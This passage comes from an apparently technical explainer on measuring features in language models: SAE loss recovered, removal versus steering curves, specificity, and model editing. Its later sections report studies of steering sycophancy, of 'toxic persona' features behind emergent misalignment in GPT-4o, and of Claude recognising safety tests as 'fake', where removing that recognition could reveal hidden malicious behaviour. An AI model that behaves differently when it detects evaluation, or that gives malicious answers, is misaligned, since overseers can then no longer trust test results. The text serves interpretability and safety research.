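| Attention, layer 4 | 83% | 95% | 0.01 |
| MLP, layer 1 | 85% | 95% | 0.06 |
| MLP, layer 2 | 99% | 88% | 0.11 |
| Residual stream, layer 2 | 96% | 94% | 0.55 |

The SAE that explains the most variance recovers the smallest share of the loss. The last row shows a weakness of loss recovered as a measure. The residual stream's SAE scores higher than the layer 2 MLP's, at 94 per cent against 88, but it raises the loss five times as much. The denominator is the rise in loss from setting the residual stream to zero, which is very large (about 9, judging by the rounded figures), so even a serious loss of accuracy is a small share of it. The SAE raises the loss by 0.55, which means the model's typical probability for the correct next token falls by a factor of about 1.7. Papers that report loss recovered should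 therefore report the rise in loss too.

Both figures are also averages over ordinary text, so an SAE could recover 95 per cent of the loss on such text and still miss most of what the model uses for one narrow task.

### Removal and steering on one curve

Removing a feature measures what it contributes at its natural strength. Steering, which adds a multiple of its direction to the activation, measures what the feature can do when amplified. Both effects can be read from the same curve. Let $g(s)$ be the output measure when the feature's coefficient is $s$ and the rest of the activation stays the same. If the natural coefficient is $f$ and steering adds $\alpha$, then

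$$\text{Removal effect} = g(f) - g(0), \qquad \text{Steering effect} = g(f + \alpha) - g(f)$$

In an invented model, the percentage of responses that show some behaviour is

$$g(s) = 2 + 90\,\frac{s^4}{s^4 + 10^4}$$

The feature's natural coefficient is 1. The table adds an invented side effect, the percentage of responses that are incoherent.

| Coefficient | Behaviour (%) | Incoherent (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
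| 0 (removed) | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1 (natural) | 2.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 1 |
| 10 | 47.0 | 3 |
| 15 | 77.2 | 9 |
| 20 | 86.7 | 24 |
| 30 | 90.9 | 61 |

Removing the feature lowers the rate of the behaviour by 0.009 percentage points. Raising its coefficient to 15 increases the rate by 75 points. If a paper reported only the second number, readers could easily conclude that this feature normally produces the behaviour.

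The slope is the change in output per unit of strength. It is about 9 points per unit at a coefficient of 10 but only 0.04 at the natural value, so a slope is meaningful only when reported with the coefficient at which it applies. The threshold is the strength at which the effect first exceeds a stated size. If that size is 5 points, the threshold here is a strength just under 5. Saturation is the flattening at the top of the curve, where raising the strength from 20 to 30 adds only 4 points.

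On prompts where the same feature's natural coefficient is 20, the pattern reverses. Removing the feature lowers the rate by 85 points, and doubling its coefficient adds only 5.

A threshold is one reason a feature can have a large steering effect but a negligible removal effect. Another is that the feature may be inactive on the prompts used, so there is nothing to subtract and the removal effect is exactly zero. The feature may also be redundant. If other features can produce the behaviour, removing this one changes little, but amplifying it can still change a lot. Finally, the steering vector might work through a normally dormant pathway, as in the earlier patching example with three units.

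To draw such a curve from a real model:

1. Choose strengths that include complete removal, the natural value and several multiples of it. Moving part of the way to zero, as in partial replacement, fills in the lower end.
2. Run the same prompts at every strength, and measure the target behaviour together with at least one behaviour that should not change.
3. Plot both against strength, and mark the range of coefficients that the feature takes on ordinary text.
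4. Repeat with random directions, adding vectors of the same lengths.

The third step is easy to skip because researchers often state steering strength relative to the length of the whole activation. If activations typically have length 100 and the feature's coefficient is usually about 5, a strength of 0.4 adds 40 units, eight times the coefficient's usual size. The fourth step shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would have caused.

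An averaged curve can also look more gradual than the model's behaviour on any one prompt. If the model's answer switches abruptly on each prompt, but at a steering strength that varies between prompts, the average will still rise smoothly.

Pharmacologists draw similar curves of response against dose, and the formula for the invented model is a version of their Hill equation. They call the range of doses that work without serious side effects the therapeutic window, which in the table runs from roughly 5 to 15. The comparison is useful because a large dose of a hormone can do things that the body's own supply never does. But the analogy is limited, because a drug has to reach its target and the body gradually breaks it down, whereas a researcher adds a steering vector exactly where it is meant to act. Researchers also can't infer the mechanism inside a network from the exponent in a fitted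 curve.

### A direction that steers sycophancy

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* measures both kinds of effect for one direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The direction, at layer 20, is the average activation during sycophantic responses minus the average during normal ones. Another model scored the responses for sycophancy, and steering against the direction lowered the mean score from 80.2 to 38.7. For comparison, the score was about 23 when the model had instructions not to be sycophantic.

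To measure the direction's natural contribution, the study ran the model with sycophantic instructions, then replaced part or all of its layer 20 activation with values from a run with the opposite instructions. It measured the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a stored normal one. Replacing only the coordinate along the direction removed 29.7 per cent of the shift in preference caused by the instructions. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.5 per cent, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8 per cent. So the direction contributes to ordinary sycophancy, but most of layer 20's contribution comes from the rest of the activation. The 29.7 per cent is not directly comparable with the fall in the sycophancy score, because that score was based on generated text and this measure used fixed answers.

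The steering effect also depended on which positions were steered. Steering with this direction at every position in the prompt and response lowered the score from 80.2 to 38.7 on 64 questions from a larger set of 300, closing about 72 per cent of the gap between sycophantic and non-sycophantic behaviour on those questions. On the full set, steering only after the first word of the response closed 21.0 per cent of the corresponding gap.

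The study used random sets of connections as controls. When steering could act only through 2,998 selected connections, the score fell to 39.4, but when it could act only through a random set, the score stayed at 79.7. This is good evidence about the route steering takes through the later layers, but it does not show how a random direction of equal length would have affected sycophancy.

### Specificity and side effects

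Specificity is the size of an effect on the target behaviour relative to its size on control behaviours:

$$\text{Specificity} = \frac{|\text{effect on the target}|}{|\text{effect on the control}|}$$

Both effects need comparable units. In the invented model, a coefficient of 10 raises the behaviour by 45 points and incoherence by 2, a ratio of about 22. At a coefficient of 15 the ratio is 9, and at 30 it is 1.5. The ratio is unstable when the change in incoherence is close to zero, so researchers should report both effects as well. The choice of control matters even more. A feature for gender will look very specific if the control task is arithmetic, but perhaps not at all specific if the task is recognising names.

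Marks and colleagues measured target and side effects together. They trained classifiers on top of their two language models to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using only male professors and female nurses, so the classifiers learned to rely on gender. A person then inspected the features with the largest effects on the classifier's accuracy and judged 55 of 67 in Pythia and 43 of 46 in Gemma irrelevant to profession. The table shows the results on a balanced set of biographies after the researchers set these features to zero. The gender columns show how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 per cent is ideal.

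| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Without random features | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Without the marked features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Same, with the final layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |

Removing the features nearly eliminated the influence of gender in both models, but it had fewer side effects in Pythia. Gemma's classifier also lost information that it needed to recognise professions, and its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession was only 50.0 per cent. Retraining the final layer on the original biased data raised that accuracy to 92.9 per cent without bringing the bias back, so the information about profession was still present in another form.

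Removing neurons was less specific. Marks and colleagues picked the 55 Pythia neurons most responsible for the gender bias using the balanced data, which the person choosing features did not have. Removing those neurons left gender accuracy at 73.2 per cent and raised profession accuracy only to 75.5 per cent, because the same neurons carried information about both.

The random features are a weak control. On average, no more than 215 of the tens of thousands of features in each Pythia SAE are active at a given position, so a random set of 55 will usually contain almost no active features to remove. Random features about as active as the marked ones would make a fairer comparison.

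### Persona features in GPT-4o

Some of the best-known steering measurements on a deployed model concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on bad data from a narrow area, such as insecure code or wrong advice about car repairs, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o, using an SAE with 2.1 million features at the middle layer.

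They first found the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. They then steered the original model with each one at a strength of 0.4, meaning the added vector was 40 per cent as long as a typical activation. They measured misalignment as the share of responses to 44 prompts that a grading model judged malicious, illegal or unethical. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest at which no more than 10 per cent of responses were incoherent. They studied the ten strongest features in detail.

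The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its effects were also fairly specific. It made the model recommend illegal actions more often without making its answers less accurate, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce accuracy.

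Because the limit on incoherence gives each feature its own steering strength, the scores rank features by how much misalignment they cause for a tolerable loss of coherence, not by their effect per unit of strength. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) steers features in smaller open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It applies the same 10 per cent limit but picks the strength that produces the most misalignment within it. The two rules give different results if misalignment peaks before incoherence reaches the limit.

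The GPT-4o study's description of its steering method doesn't mention random directions as a control. The first sweep is a partial substitute, because it compared 1,000 learned directions at one strength and most had less effect than the ten finalists. But those candidates were not random, and choosing the best ten on the same 44 prompts probably inflates their scores. Subtracting the directions worked in the fine-tuned models, which is stronger evidence because the first sweep steered only the original model.

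Removing a feature subtracts only as much of it as each token's activation contains, so it changes nothing where the feature is inactive. This experiment instead subtracted the same vector from every token, at the highest strength the incoherence limit allowed, which can push the activation far past the point where the feature is absent. The result shows that the direction can suppress misalignment, but it doesn't measure how much of the misalignment came from the feature at its natural strength.

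Further results from the study suggest that the feature's natural activation must pass a threshold before misalignment appears. The feature became substantially more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, but those models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code. A curve like the invented one would produce this pattern, but each mixture of data also trained a different model, so something other than the feature's strength could explain it.

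### Concept vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a better control for size. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied which internal representations a model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction that most increases the model's tendency to say that word, now or later, averaged over a thousand varied prompts. Activations that combine a few of these directions make up what they call the J-space.

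They then took vectors that represent whole concepts, such as rugby, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. To compare the two parts, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item that was not among its ten most likely answers. They counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the top five.

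| What the swap used | Successful swaps |
|---|---:|
| The word's own direction | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

All the changes had the same length, so differences in size cannot explain the gap between 59 and 5 per cent. The control was the remainder of the same vector, which is in one respect a harder test than a random direction because the remainder is also related to the concept. The remainder's success rate fell to zero when Gurnee and colleagues stopped it from influencing the J-space in later layers.

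But making the lengths equal means that the experiment measures how much each part can do per unit of length, rather than how much it does at its natural length. If the J-space part has about 6.5 per cent of the variance, the remainder is naturally about 3.8 times as long, so rescaling amplifies the J-space part relative to the remainder. Gurnee and colleagues also recognise that some of the result follows from how they defined the J-space, which was by its effect on the words that the model produces.

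In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added a concept to the user's message at varying strengths and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. Adding the J-space part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as adding the word's own direction did. Adding the remainder seldom did so, even at several times the strength. The effect was also specific to the right moment. After they added "lightning", the model named it when asked about the thought but did not say it earlier in the reply.

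Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space content, which comes closer than steering to measuring its natural contribution. Anthropic reports that without access to the J-space, Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order cognitive functions. Because the model stayed fluent, this is a specific effect rather than general damage. In some safety tests, the J-space contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. Gurnee and colleagues report that removing these representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. If so, recognising the test was affecting the model's behaviour without any amplification.

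### Whether a large effect shows where to edit

Researchers can use effect sizes to decide which part of a model to change. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that middle MLP layers store facts, then edited facts by changing the weights of one such layer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* For individual facts, they compared the restoration effect at each layer with how well an edit at that layer replaced the fact. The restoration effects were essentially no use for choosing which layer to edit, and edits could change facts even at layers where tracing had found little. In one variant of the task, restoration effects were related to editing success, but knowing which layer had been edited still predicted success far better.

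The difference between removal and steering helps explain this. Tracing measures which layers the model's existing answer passes through. An edit inserts a new answer, which later layers may use even if the old answer never depended on the edited layer.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) optimised edits to a few attention heads to make a model more truthful. They found that editing randomly chosen heads could work as well as training the whole model. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour normally depends on the edited component.

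Localisation can still help when it identifies the right mechanism. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues found that editing only the components that look up a fact was more robust to rephrased questions and to retraining than editing components chosen by their effect on the output. Measured effects are also a more direct guide when the planned edit is the same intervention used to measure them. Marks and colleagues chose Pythia features purely by how much removing them reduced the classifier's reliance on gender. Deleting those features left gender accuracy at 54.3 per cent and profession accuracy at 88.5 per cent, almost exactly what the person's choices had achieved.
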